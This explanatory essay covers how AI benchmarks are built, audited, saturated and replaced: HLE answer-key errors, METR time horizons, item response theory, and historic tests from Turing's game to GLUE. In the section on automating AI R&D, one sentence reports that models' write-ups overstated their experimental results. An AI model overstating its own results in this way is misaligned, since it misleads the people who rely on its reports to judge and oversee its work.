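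Human review should catch such errors, but The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that HLE's expert reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check the answer in full. Filtering can also leave items whose answers are debatable. In the MNLI and SNLI experiments, the items that survived were the ones on which human annotators had disagreed most, and stronger adversaries left more of them. Phang and colleagues couldn't tell whether these items were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled.

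Several groups have audited HLE:

- FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for science, compared answers in biology and chemistry with the published literature in 2025. It judged about 29% of them wrong or misleading.
- *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) found that 16 of 99 closely reviewed physics questions had reference answers that were incorrect or physically impossible. The reviewers had already set aside questions that only tested recall.
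- *HLE-Verified* (2026) covers all 2,500 questions. According to *ATLAS*, its current release classes 668 as sound, 1,143 as revised and 689 as uncertain.

These figures can't be combined into one error rate, because the audits covered different subjects and applied different standards. Nor did a revised question necessarily have a wrong answer. The change in scores better indicates how much the errors mattered. In *HLE-Verified*, models gained 7 to 10 points on average after the corrections, and 30 to 40 points on items with a faulty question or answer. If the whole gain came from those items, they made up between about a sixth and a third of the exam. The gain also suggests that the models hadn't simply memorized the wrong answers, since correcting the answer key would then have lowered their scores.

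As with FrontierMath, wrong answer keys lower the highest score a model can reach. If a quarter of HLE's answers are wrong, a score of 55% is out of a possible 75% or so. Scale Labs refers to a "noise ceiling" that frontier models will begin to hit. To prepare for this, the Center for AI Safety maintains HLE-Rolling, which it corrects over time. The September 2026 update also replaced some easy questions with harder ones from the held-out set. If "easy" means easy for current models, this repeats the filter and will lower their scores again.

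The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI have also produced HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge. Artificial Analysis adopted it in October 2026 and reported a top score of 68% for Claude Opus 5.5, with GPT-6 Astra at 64%. Both models scored 78% on the reasoning half, but on the knowledge half Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58% and GPT-6 Astra 50%. The 68% can't be compared directly with the 55% on the original exam, because the model is newer and both the mix of questions and the answer keys have changed.

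### A specific weakness or an overall level

A test built from failures is good evidence of a specific weakness, as long as the answer keys are right. RoBERTa-Large's below-chance scores show that it consistently misread certain kinds of statement, and a developer could study those items to find out why. Humanity's First Exam, the set of simple prompts described earlier, serves a similar purpose without relying on a model filter. Kelly and colleagues chose its prompts to be easy for people and surprising for a model to fail. Extra reasoning time helped much less with visual problems than with text problems, so a developer would know to examine how models handle the visual ones.

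A test that leaves out the questions current models can answer is poor evidence of their overall ability. Estimating that ability requires a record of the removed questions. Artificial Analysis provides one for CritPt v2, which tests research-level physics. The benchmark began with 70 questions and dropped the 30 that seven frontier models had all solved in five out of five attempts. Luck played almost no part in the removals, since each required 35 correct answers out of 35.

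GPT-6 Astra scores 72% on the 40 questions that remain, and Claude Opus 5.5 scores 61%. If both models can also solve the 30 easier questions that were removed, their scores on the full set would be about 84% and 78%. The harder version nearly doubles the gap, from 6 points to 11, which makes it more useful for ranking the two. But the 84% is the better estimate of how much of the original benchmark GPT-6 Astra can solve.

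## Can a test keep changing and still measure progress?

Dropping the questions that models have mastered, as happened with CritPt, keeps a test useful for ranking but makes new scores hard to compare with old ones. Maintainers of dynamic benchmarks make such changes routinely, replacing questions or generating new ones. They may want to stop models from recalling answers or to keep the test hard, and a design that achieves one aim may do little for the other.

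### Dated questions and templates

LiveBench and LiveCodeBench use recent material to guard against contamination. LiveBench takes questions from sources such as new mathematics contests, research papers and news articles, and its maintainers replace the questions over time. LiveCodeBench collects problems from programming contests and records their dates, so evaluators can exclude problems that appeared before a model's training data ended.

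A fair comparison of models requires problems that are newer than the training data of every model compared. Suppose a benchmark gains 40 problems a month and the newest model's training data ended three months ago. Only 120 problems are new to all the models, and a score of 50% on them has a standard error of about 4.6 points. Evaluators could include older problems to reduce this error, but the newest model may have seen some of them.

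Batches also differ in difficulty, so a later model's higher score may only mean that it had easier questions. Evaluators can check by running an older model on the new batch, if its developer still offers it.

LiveBench became saturated even though its questions are refreshed, because new questions of the same kind are about as hard as the old ones. A model that has learned to solve them will do well on each new batch. Memorized answers explain little of these high scores, but the scores still don't distinguish the top models from one another.

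Templates supply new items without waiting for new contests. A template might read "A shop packs N pencils into boxes of K. How many boxes does it fill?", and a program chooses the numbers and calculates the answer. Changing the numbers works well against verbatim memorization, as Schaeffer and colleagues showed with MATH problems. But a model can also learn the template, since every item made from it is solved the same way. Larger numbers make the items harder, but mostly because the arithmetic is harder.

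### Tasks with adjustable difficulty

MirrorCode, a programming benchmark developed by Epoch AI and METR, is meant to stay hard for longer. The model has to rewrite a command-line program so that the copy behaves exactly like the original. It gets the documentation but not the source code, and it can run the original any number of times to see how it responds to different inputs. The program may be a small utility that lists files or a complete programming language. Tom Adamczewski, who works on the benchmark at Epoch AI, thinks it could scale from about ten lines of code to tens of millions.

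Models improved faster than he had planned for, and many tasks from early in the project were saturated before the benchmark came out. In tests before the release, the best models fairly reliably completed everything below the hardest level, which had programs of roughly 100,000 lines of code. For example, they could rebuild a program of about 16,000 lines that converts Markdown text to web pages. Adamczewski guessed that an experienced engineer would need several weeks to do this without AI, but nobody had timed one.

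MirrorCode's designers can keep adding larger programs, at least until they reach the largest that people have written. The benchmark protects less well against contamination, because many well-known programs have public source code that a model may have trained on. It also covers only work that comes with a complete specification. A model can always check its copy against the original program, whereas an engineer on an ordinary project often has to find out what the customer wants.

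### Questions without a published answer

Another way to keep answers out of the training data is to ask questions that nobody has answered. FrontierMath: Open Problems consists of unsolved problems from mathematical research, so there are no solutions for a developer to obtain, whereas OpenAI obtained the solutions to most of the original FrontierMath. Each contributor writes a program to verify proposed solutions, and Greg Burnham of Epoch AI reviews every problem. He considers finding suitable problems the main bottleneck, because they have to be unsolved, reasonably interesting and possible to check by computer.

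A failure on one of these problems is much less informative than a success, because nobody knows whether the problem is slightly or far too hard for the model. Once someone publishes a solution, later models may have been trained on it. First Proof, a related project, uses questions from mathematicians' own research whose answers aren't yet public. If it releases questions in a batch, evaluators can give the same batch to several models before any answers spread.

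Evaluators can also test models on a discovery that people have made but the models haven't seen. Epoch AI did this in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), which compared training methods invented by models with a recent one invented by people. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the improvement that the human method produced, and Claude Fable 5's achieved 2%, despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. The models' write-ups overstated these results.

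Two newer models that already knew of the human method did better but still did not fully solve the task. We can't tell how much of their improvement came from greater research ability and how much from having read about the method. Their failure to fully solve the task is easier to interpret, since knowing the method should have helped.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions from unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who did the original work rejected both results. Two questions are too few to estimate how often agents would fail, but the outcome suggests that an agent can build and run experiments without producing research that specialists accept.

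Evaluators can use tests like these only once, because models trained after the answer becomes public no longer face the same test. To measure progress over several years, they need a series of tests and a way to compare their difficulty. They can give a new test to an old model that took an earlier one, and its scores on the two tests make a common scale possible.

### One scale for different tests

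Item response theory, a set of statistical methods from educational testing, estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each item from the same table of results. In its two-parameter form, the probability that a model solves an item is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is the item's discrimination, meaning how steeply the chance of success rises with ability. A model whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance. If its ability is one unit higher, the chance is 73% when a = 1 and 88% when a = 2.

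Suppose all items have a = 1, the old test's items have a difficulty of 0, and three models get the following scores:

| Model | Old test | New test | Estimated ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 27% | not taken | −1 |
| Y | 73% | 27% | 1 |
| Z | not taken | 50% | 2 |

Model Y took both tests. Its scores put it one unit above the old items and one unit below the new ones, so the new items have a difficulty of 2. Z scored 50% on the new items, so its ability is also 2. Z is therefore three units above X, although they did not take the same test, and we can predict that Z would have scored 88% on the old test.

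The result depends heavily on Y. Suppose Y had memorized some of the old items and would have scored only 50% without that help. Y's true ability would then be 0, the new items would have a difficulty of 1, and Z would be only two units above X. Y's contaminated score would have made the progress from X to Z look 50% larger than it was, even though Z never took the contaminated test.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) used a method of this kind to combine many benchmarks, because most saturate too quickly to show long-run trends. This work led to the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) applied the formula above to several mathematics benchmarks, from school competitions to FrontierMath, and set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130 and GPT-5 scored 150. These numbers are a convention, so they don't mean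 GPT-5 is 15% more capable.

The same study found strong evidence that progress had accelerated on three of four measures, including the general index and the mathematics scale. Reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models. The study found no acceleration on the fourth measure, WeirdML, a set of programming tasks that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, but WeirdML had little data from before reasoning models. Epoch AI cautions that the three accelerating measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check answers and developers can train models against those checks.

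Any claim about acceleration also depends on which gains count as equal. The formula treats a rise from 50% to 73% on an item as the same gain in ability as a rise from 73% to 88%. A different formula might fit the scores about as well but give gains of different sizes. The ranking of the models would probably change little, but progress could appear to accelerate more or less.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

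Points on an ability scale mean little to most readers. METR's time horizon uses nearly the same formula but measures difficulty by the time a person needs for the task. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe how this worked for the 228 software tasks that METR used until the autumn:

1. Software engineers attempt each task while METR times them, typically about four attempts per task. METR combines the times of the successful attempts into an average (the geometric mean).
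2. Each model attempts the tasks several times, and a program decides whether each attempt succeeded. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* gives the usual number of runs as about eight per task.
3. For each model, METR fits the curve P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(h − log₂ t))), where t is the human time in minutes.
4. The 50% time horizon is the value of t at which P is 50%, which is 2ʰ minutes.

If h is 6 and β is 0.6, the horizon is 64 minutes. The curve predicts that this model will solve 92% of tasks that take a person four minutes and 35% of those that take 128 minutes. Its 80% horizon is only about 13 minutes, so a user who needs reliable results can expect them only on much shorter tasks.

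The horizon calculation ignores how long the model itself works. At its horizon, where it succeeds 50% of the time, a model probably solves some tasks almost every time and others almost never. In the data that Nguyen and Fithian analysed, a model's repeated runs on the same task all had the same outcome in 83% of cases. That figure would have been about 60% if success had depended only on the model and how long the task takes a human.

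### Longer tasks and weaker judgment

METR's tasks were too short for the models of 2026. Most of the tasks behind the original calculation had taken people eight hours or less, according to METR's February progress report (METR, 2026). In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, METR's Cotra (2026) revisited a January forecast that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours within weeks of that forecast.

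In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's update, which added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites The Information, models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months, about a tenfold increase per year. Cotra says the horizon doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025.

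Models did worse on tasks that required judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments less well than humans did. These results fit Epoch AI's caution about programming and mathematics, but they can't be plotted on the same chart as the time horizons. When experts reject every attempt, the result doesn't show how close the models came, so detecting progress would require a second test.

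### How reliable are the horizons?

Some of the uncertainty comes from the small number of tasks. In March 2026, METR's estimates used about 230 tasks that ranged from one second to more than 20 hours, with none longer than 30 hours (METR, 2026). METR reported that the choice of tasks alone could often double or halve a horizon. Fitting other reasonable curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

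Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at UC Berkeley, questioned the assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They estimated the shape of the relationship from the data and found that difficulty hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. Their method also predicted results on tasks outside the fitted data better than the standard method.

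Their analysis is consistent with METR's trend. When they plotted the models' estimated abilities instead of their time horizons and rescaled the result, the points almost coincided with METR's original ones. The chart may therefore be a good record of ability even where the hours are wrong. The larger problem is with tasks longer than 30 hours, where Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that the relationship between human time and difficulty stays the same. The relationship may not hold in other fields either. They cite studies of video understanding and of a broad range of economically relevant tasks in which human time predicted AI success poorly.

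The human times are uncertain too. METR couldn't get a valid measurement for 29% of the 228 tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. In a LessWrong post, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons with this uncertainty included, which widened the confidence intervals by 14%. Taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because averaging only the successful times makes tasks that people often fail look shorter than they are. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

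The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If every human time is wrong by the same factor, every horizon moves by that factor and the growth rate stays the same, but an error that grows with task length would change the growth rate. Suppose the measured horizon rises from 1 hour to 32 hours in 18 months, which is five doublings at 3.6 months each. If METR had timed unusually fast engineers on the long tasks, and typical engineers would need 64 hours for a 32-hour task, the true rise would be six doublings at 3 months each. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this bias and asked METR for the data. The bias matters more now that METR has added tasks whose human times are estimates.

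Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects to using the chart to predict what AI can do at work. In Naam's comparison, horizons at 80% success were 33 times as long as the figure OpenAI had published about its internal use of AI, and 41 times as long as Google's. However, Naam inferred the horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index instead of using METR's measurements, and the companies may define a task or a success differently. Even so, a gap this large makes it unsafe to assume that a model with a one-week horizon can take over a week of an employee's ordinary work.

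### The cost of harder tests

Longer tasks cost more to test, partly because people have to do them too. One METR researcher, writing in a personal capacity in early 2026, considered having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks. This would require 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than $1 million, not counting the cost of writing the tasks. It would also take months, and models might master the tasks before the test was ready. The researcher expected the problem to get worse.

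Epoch AI's benchmark developers agree that costs are rising but think good tests are becoming more valuable too. Adamczewski argues that knowing what AI can do matters more as AI becomes more powerful. He adds that if all other benchmarks were saturated, the only unsaturated one would be extremely valuable to the team that had it. Burnham suggests judging the money spent on benchmarks as a share of AI companies' revenue. He also thinks there is plenty of material for new benchmarks. If someone spends half a day trying to get a model to do a useful task and it still fails, that task could be the start of one.

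Time may be harder to find than money. Burnham recommends releasing a small trial version first and dropping the project if models already do well on it. Several people can write items in parallel, and AI can help. Adamczewski guesses that AI doubles his speed, though he admits that people are bad at estimating this. Models mastered many of MirrorCode's tasks while he was still building it, which gives some support to the pessimists.

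The two sides also want different things from a test. Burnham thinks a benchmark is useful even if it is saturated on release, because it shows that models can do something people weren't sure about. The METR researcher was looking for an upper limit on what models can do, and a saturated test can't provide one. Harder tests may therefore remain affordable as a way to describe progress but arrive too late to show that a new model lacks an ability.

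METR has also tried to measure progress without writing harder items. In its pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active working time to make a program for fine-tuning a model run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that others reached with Opus 4.6 in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This design has no pass mark for models to saturate, and because both groups do the same task, nobody has to estimate its difficulty. But the pilot covered only one task, and the speed-up could be quite different on another.

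## Which tests of machine intelligence were passed and then set aside before 2020?

Once a machine can do something, people often stop counting it as a sign of intelligence, a reaction known as the AI effect. Pamela McCorduck, a historian of the field, called this an "odd paradox" because other fields absorbed each success and left AI researchers with the unsolved problems. In 2002 the roboticist Rodney Brooks said that people dismiss a system as "just computation" once they understand how it works.

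Some philosophers reply that people may have good reasons for changing their minds. A test usually stands in for some wider ability, and if a machine passes without that ability, the test was a poor stand-in. To judge whether a change of mind was justified, we need to know what people expected before the machine passed and whether it turned out to have the wider ability.

### Turing's game and his list

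In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) considered the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss and replaced it with a question about a game. In the imitation game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part.

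In 1950, Alan Turing predicted that in about fifty years, computers with a billion bits of storage (about 125 megabytes) would play the imitation game well enough that an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of identifying them after five minutes. He also expected that educated people would by then speak of machines thinking without expecting disagreement. He accepted that a machine might think in a way so unlike ours that it would lose the game, so failing wouldn't prove that it couldn't think.

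Turing collected examples of things people said a machine would never do, including having a sense of humour, learning from experience, using words properly, making someone fall in love with it and doing something really new. He thought people were generalizing from the machines they had seen, each built for one narrow purpose. He also warned that describing how a machine could do one of these things wouldn't impress the doubters, because they would find any mechanical method "really rather base".

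Arthur Samuel's checkers program improved by learning from experience and beat a former Connecticut champion, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus reported in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965). Dreyfus did not think this showed that machines would go much further. He classed checkers as simple enough for a computer to calculate, but put chess and go among the activities that a computer could handle "to only a small extent".

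Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, objected that checkers and chess differ only in degree. A checkers position has about 7 legal moves on average, and a chess position has about 30. Looking six moves ahead requires examining about 118,000 sequences in checkers and 729 million in chess. The number of chess sequences was a large obstacle for 1960s computers, but faster ones could overcome it.

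### Four predictions for 1967

Some of the field's founders set goalposts that their own machines missed. In a lecture in November 1957, published as Simon and Newell's *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), Herbert Simon presented four predictions that he had made with Allen Newell. Within ten years:

- a digital computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it
- a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem
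- a computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value
- most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of statements about them

Simon also said machines that think, learn and create already existed, and that "in a visible future" they would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind.

By 1965 the chess prediction looked doubtful. Dreyfus reported that in 1960 the program Newell and Simon had written with J. C. Shaw lost to a ten-year-old beginner in 35 moves. Enthusiasts had meanwhile moved the goalposts in the machine's favour by lowering the standard for the theorem prediction. The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby praised a geometry program for a proof that he said the greatest mathematicians had missed for 2,000 years. The theorem was an elementary one about the angles of an isosceles triangle, and Dreyfus found that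 Pappus had announced the proof in about AD 300.

A computer did beat the world chess champion in 1997, almost 40 years after the lecture. In an email exchange (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), Simon called the predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again for the same reasons. That assessment is generous, because although he was right that a digital computer could do it, it took four times as long as he had said. His broader claim was harder to check because "visible" doesn't specify a date. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) concluded about 60 years later that we were still some distance from the future he had described.

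### Dreyfus loses a game of chess

Dreyfus argued that computers would struggle at chess. To choose a move, a program has to judge whether a piece is in danger, which depends on the rest of the position, including who is attacking and whether either side can force checkmate. Judging those things may in turn require knowing which pieces are in danger. A person defines danger only as precisely as the move requires. According to Dreyfus, a program must either cut the definition short and play crudely, or keep going in circles and never move.

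Dreyfus also wrote that "no chess program can play even amateur chess". In 1967 Papert arranged for him to play a program written by Richard Greenblatt of MIT and later known as Mac Hack, and Dreyfus lost badly. SIGART, a computing newsletter, printed the game with that sentence as its only comment. Dreyfus replied that the newsletter had misquoted him, because he had been stating a fact about existing programs and had made no prediction.

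Dreyfus was right about the sentence, which described the programs of 1965. But Papert pointed out that the same work also predicted that computers would soon reach the boundary of what they could do, and that significant progress on games like chess would have to wait for an entirely different kind of computer. Papert asked whether Greenblatt's program counted as significant progress. If it didn't, because it wasn't world champion, computers could reach ordinary human ability without crossing the boundary. If it did, Dreyfus's way of locating the boundary had failed.

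The game was weak evidence of how well the program played. Dreyfus called himself a rank amateur, but *The chess game “Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack Ⅵ” (1967) annotated* (2017), written by a chess coach, judged that he was simply a beginner. Papert's remark that the program played creditably in tournaments is better evidence that it had reached amateur level. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books thought Dreyfus admitted his defeat "a trifle gracelessly".

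### ELIZA and its users

A very simple program made many people feel understood in conversation, which was supposed to be harder to fake than a game. Weizenbaum (1966), in *ELIZA*, explained that his program answered a typed sentence by finding a keyword, splitting the sentence around it according to a template, and rearranging the pieces. Given "It seems that you hate me", for instance, it could take the words between "you" and "me", regardless of their meaning, and put them into a stock question, "What makes you think I hate you".

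ELIZA's best-known script imitated a psychotherapist. Weizenbaum chose this role because a therapist can seem to know almost nothing about the world without arousing suspicion. If a patient mentions a boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has a reason for asking. A person who assumes the same of ELIZA credits the program with understanding it doesn't have.

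Weizenbaum wasn't trying to pass a test when he wrote ELIZA. *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024) argues that he intended it as a platform for research on conversation between people and machines. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World’s First Chatbot*, users confided in ELIZA even after he had explained that it understood nothing. His secretary, who had watched him build it, asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it alone. The experience led him to question Turing's idea that convincing conversation is a sign of intelligence. In a 1976 book, discussed in *The Limits of Computation*, he went further and argued that human thought can't be reduced to logical functions.

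Weizenbaum also described the AI effect before it had a name. Once someone explains a program, he wrote, the observer thinks "I could have written that" and moves it from the shelf marked "intelligent" to the one for curios. He wanted readers to do the same with ELIZA. They had good reason to, because an explanation that makes a program look ordinary also shows where it will fail. For example, a system that only rearranges the user's words can't answer a question about boats.

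### Hofstadter, Deep Blue and AlphaGo

Douglas Hofstadter helped popularize the best-known statement of the AI effect, that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) he called it "Tesler's theorem", after the computer scientist Larry Tesler. Tesler later said that he had actually defined intelligence as whatever machines haven't done yet.

In the same book Hofstadter predicted that only a program with general intelligence would beat everyone at chess. He changed his mind in 1996, when IBM's Deep Blue won a game against the world champion, Garry Kasparov. He told *The New York Times* that he used to think chess required thought and now realized that it didn't. He added that Kasparov might still be a deep thinker, but that a machine could play chess without deep thought.

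Deep Blue won a six-game match against Kasparov on May 11, 1997. It could examine about 200 million positions a second and scored them with rules its designers had built in. It couldn't play any other game or discuss poetry. Critics were right that it relied on brute force, and Hofstadter had stated in advance what he expected a champion program to be like, so he had good grounds to revise his view of chess. The result also undermined Dreyfus's argument. He may have been right about how humans play, but a fast enough computer could win with crude judgments of danger.

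Go seemed likely to take computers longer to master than chess because it has far more possible moves. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the leading professional Lee Sedol four games to one. It combined search with neural networks trained on human games and on games the program played against itself. The networks suggested moves and estimated who was winning, so programmers did not have to define fully what makes a position good.

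AlphaGo could only play go, but its methods proved more general. A successor, AlphaZero, learned go, chess and the Japanese game shogi. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) credits AlphaGo's techniques with influencing later research, including work on the negotiation game Diplomacy. It also says that nobody believed mastering checkers, chess or go was essential to building an intelligent agent, since most people play these games poorly and are no less intelligent for it. That view of the games is reasonable now, but it is less accurate as history, because Hofstadter had expected a chess champion to need general intelligence.

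### A chatbot passes the Turing test

In June 2014 the University of Reading announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. It posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy and, in five-minute conversations, persuaded 10 of 30 judges that it was human. Like ELIZA's therapist persona, this one helped excuse odd answers, which judges could attribute to the boy's age or imperfect English.

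The organizers took their 30% pass mark from Turing's prediction that interrogators would be right no more than 70% of the time. But Turing was forecasting how far computers would get by about 2000, not setting a pass mark. In the game itself, he compared the interrogator's errors with those made when a man and a woman played. With only 30 judges, the chatbot's score of 33% has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, so it doesn't establish that the chatbot would fool 30% of a larger group.

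Kocijan and colleagues cite Goostman as a clearly unintelligent program that people declared a winner. The contest had used an easier standard than Turing's game, so people could reject the victory without abandoning his test. A language model passed a controlled three-person version of Turing's test in 2025.

### The Winograd Schema Challenge

Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge in 2010 to replace the Turing test with one that would be trivial to mark and difficult to game. It was named after the computer scientist Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis contained the sentence "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Here "they" refers to the councilmen, but if "feared" is changed to "advocated", it refers to the demonstrators. Since only one word changes, the reader seems to need some knowledge of why officials refuse permits to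 work out who "they" are.

Each schema is a pair of sentences like these, which differ in only one or two words. Levesque's rules were meant to exclude shortcuts:

- The meaning of a single word must not settle the answer. A sentence about women who stopped taking pills because they were "pregnant" or "carcinogenic" breaks this rule, since pills can't be pregnant.
- Words that often occur together must not give the answer away. A racecar passing a school bus because it was going so "fast" breaks this rule, because "racecar" and "fast" often appear together.
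- Both sentences must sound natural, ideally so natural that the reader doesn't notice the ambiguity.

The test uses one sentence from each pair, chosen at random. A program that always picks the nearest noun is right for one version and wrong for the other, so it scores 50% on average, while people score about 95%.

Schemas were harder to write than Levesque and his colleagues expected. Ernest Davis, who wrote most of the collection, produced about three an hour, and the standard set never reached 300 sentences. Other researchers later found that 37 of the 273 sentences in the most widely used version broke the rule about associated words. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the owner has to get "it" repaired, and people talk about repairing roofs far more often than repairing trees.

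Several researchers warned in advance that a machine could pass the challenge without common sense. Hofstadter wrote to Davis in February 2011 that it would produce "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" and no progress on understanding. Ed Hovy thought a smart graduate student could solve it with the right resources. Craig Boutilier asked the designers whether success on the challenge alone would convince them that a system was intelligent. Others suggested requiring systems to explain their answers, but the designers left this out because they had no clear way to mark explanations.

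Early systems did poorly on the challenge. Six entered the only competition, in 2016, most of them built around hand-coded knowledge. They faced 60 pronoun questions from published texts, which the organizers had chosen to be about as difficult as the schemas, and the best system scored 58%. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) dates the first better-than-chance result on the original sentences to 2018, at 57.1%. Scores then rose sharply with large language models that had learned from huge amounts of text and were trained further on similar pronoun questions. Vid Kocijan, a graduate student, as Hovy had foreseen, reached 72.5% with colleagues in May 2019, and another group reached 90.1% that November.

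The 37 flawed sentences could explain the 2018 score but not the later ones. A program that solved those 37 and guessed the other 236 would score about 57%. To score 90.1%, a model that solved all 37 would still have to solve about 89% of the rest. However, Kocijan and colleagues cite a study by Elazar and others that attributed the apparent progress to lenient scoring, remaining clues in the sentences and knowledge leaked from large training sets. When the researchers corrected for these, existing models performed significantly worse.

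Kocijan and colleagues, who include several designers of the Winograd Schema Challenge, concluded that solving it is not a substitute for common-sense reasoning. They had assumed that a machine would need the same knowledge as a person to work out what a pronoun refers to. Language models could do it in another way, and often couldn't give or even pick out the right explanation for a correct answer. The sentences also covered only part of common sense. For instance, only one schema involved reasoning about what somebody knows about another person's beliefs.

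They suspect that no collection of short, similar questions can test common sense properly, because developers can always train a system on comparable ones. They suggest harder tasks, such as answering open questions about a long document or carrying out a new task from spoken or written instructions, though these are more difficult to mark. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* similarly points out that requiring explanations would make an already laborious test harder to build or score.

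Their verdict fits the models of 2019 better than current ones. Language models now routinely do both kinds of task they suggested. The leading models of 2026 also get nearly all the simple prompts in Humanity's First Exam right. The systems that beat the Winograd challenge lacked reliable common sense, but they used a method that later produced much more of it. Hofstadter was right about the test, but he was too pessimistic about where work on such narrow problems might lead.

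### Did the systems have the wider ability?

| System | What people expected a success to show | Did the system have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Mac Hack, 1967 | Amateur-level chess | Yes |
| AlphaGo, 2016 | Judgment that programmers couldn't reduce to rules | Yes, but only in go |
| Language models on Winograd schemas, 2019 | Common sense | Not reliably, though later models have much more |
| ELIZA, 1966 | Understanding of a conversation | No |
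| Deep Blue, 1997 | General intelligence | No |
| Eugene Goostman, 2014 | Ability to think | No |

The AI effect explains few of these cases, if it means discounting an ability that a machine really has. Deep Blue and ELIZA lacked the intelligence people had expected, as closer study of how they worked showed. The mistake was the earlier assumption that only an intelligent system could play championship chess or hold a convincing conversation.

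Famous contests may make the AI effect look rarer than it is. Researchers once considered reading printed text and recognizing speech central problems of AI. As systems became able to do both reliably, people stopped calling these abilities intelligence and came to treat them as ordinary engineering.

### GLUE and SuperGLUE

By 2018 researchers were testing language models on collections of tasks instead of a single challenge. GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation) averaged a model's scores on nine tasks, such as judging whether two questions mean the same thing. Its developers hoped to reward models that could handle many kinds of language task.

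One of GLUE's nine tasks came from Winograd schemas. It presented each schema as a pair of statements and asked whether the second followed from the first. For the sentence about the councilmen, the second statement might be that the demonstrators feared violence. In 2018, leading models did no better on this task than a program that always gave the most common answer. By June 2019, a model had scored 89.0%. Part of the improvement came from turning the questions back into pronoun problems, which models answered much more accurately. The earlier scores had therefore understated what models could do with the sentences.

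Models beat GLUE's human baseline, which came from non-experts, about a year after GLUE appeared. This was weak evidence of general language understanding, because developers usually trained a separate copy of the model for each task, and each copy could learn quirks of that task's data. RoBERTa, which also beat the baseline, still misclassified many of the statements that people wrote to fool it for Adversarial NLI.

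GLUE's developers introduced SuperGLUE in 2019 because GLUE left little room to measure further progress. They kept GLUE's two hardest tasks, including the Winograd schemas, and added six that were difficult for models at the time. The best model they first tested scored nearly 20 points below people. By early 2021, models had passed the human baseline on SuperGLUE too.

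## Which tests have been passed and replaced since 2020?

After GLUE and SuperGLUE, researchers turned to tests of a single general model's existing knowledge, such as MMLU, a multiple-choice exam released in September 2020. Companies soon began publishing tables of scores on MMLU and similar benchmarks when they introduced new models. Most of these benchmarks became saturated within four years.

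| Test | Released | Early frontier score | Saturated | Successors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | September 2020 | 43.9% (GPT-3) | 2024 | MMLU-Pro, Humanity's Last Exam |
| MATH | March 2021 | 5.2% (GPT-3) | About the end of 2024 | AIME, FrontierMath |
| HumanEval | July 2021 | 28.8% (Codex) | 2024 | LiveCodeBench, SWE-bench |
| GSM8K | October 2021 | 55% (GPT-3 with a second model checking its answers) | 2024 | MATH, AIME |
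| GPQA Diamond | November 2023 | 39% (GPT-4) | About the end of 2025 | Humanity's Last Exam, CritPt |
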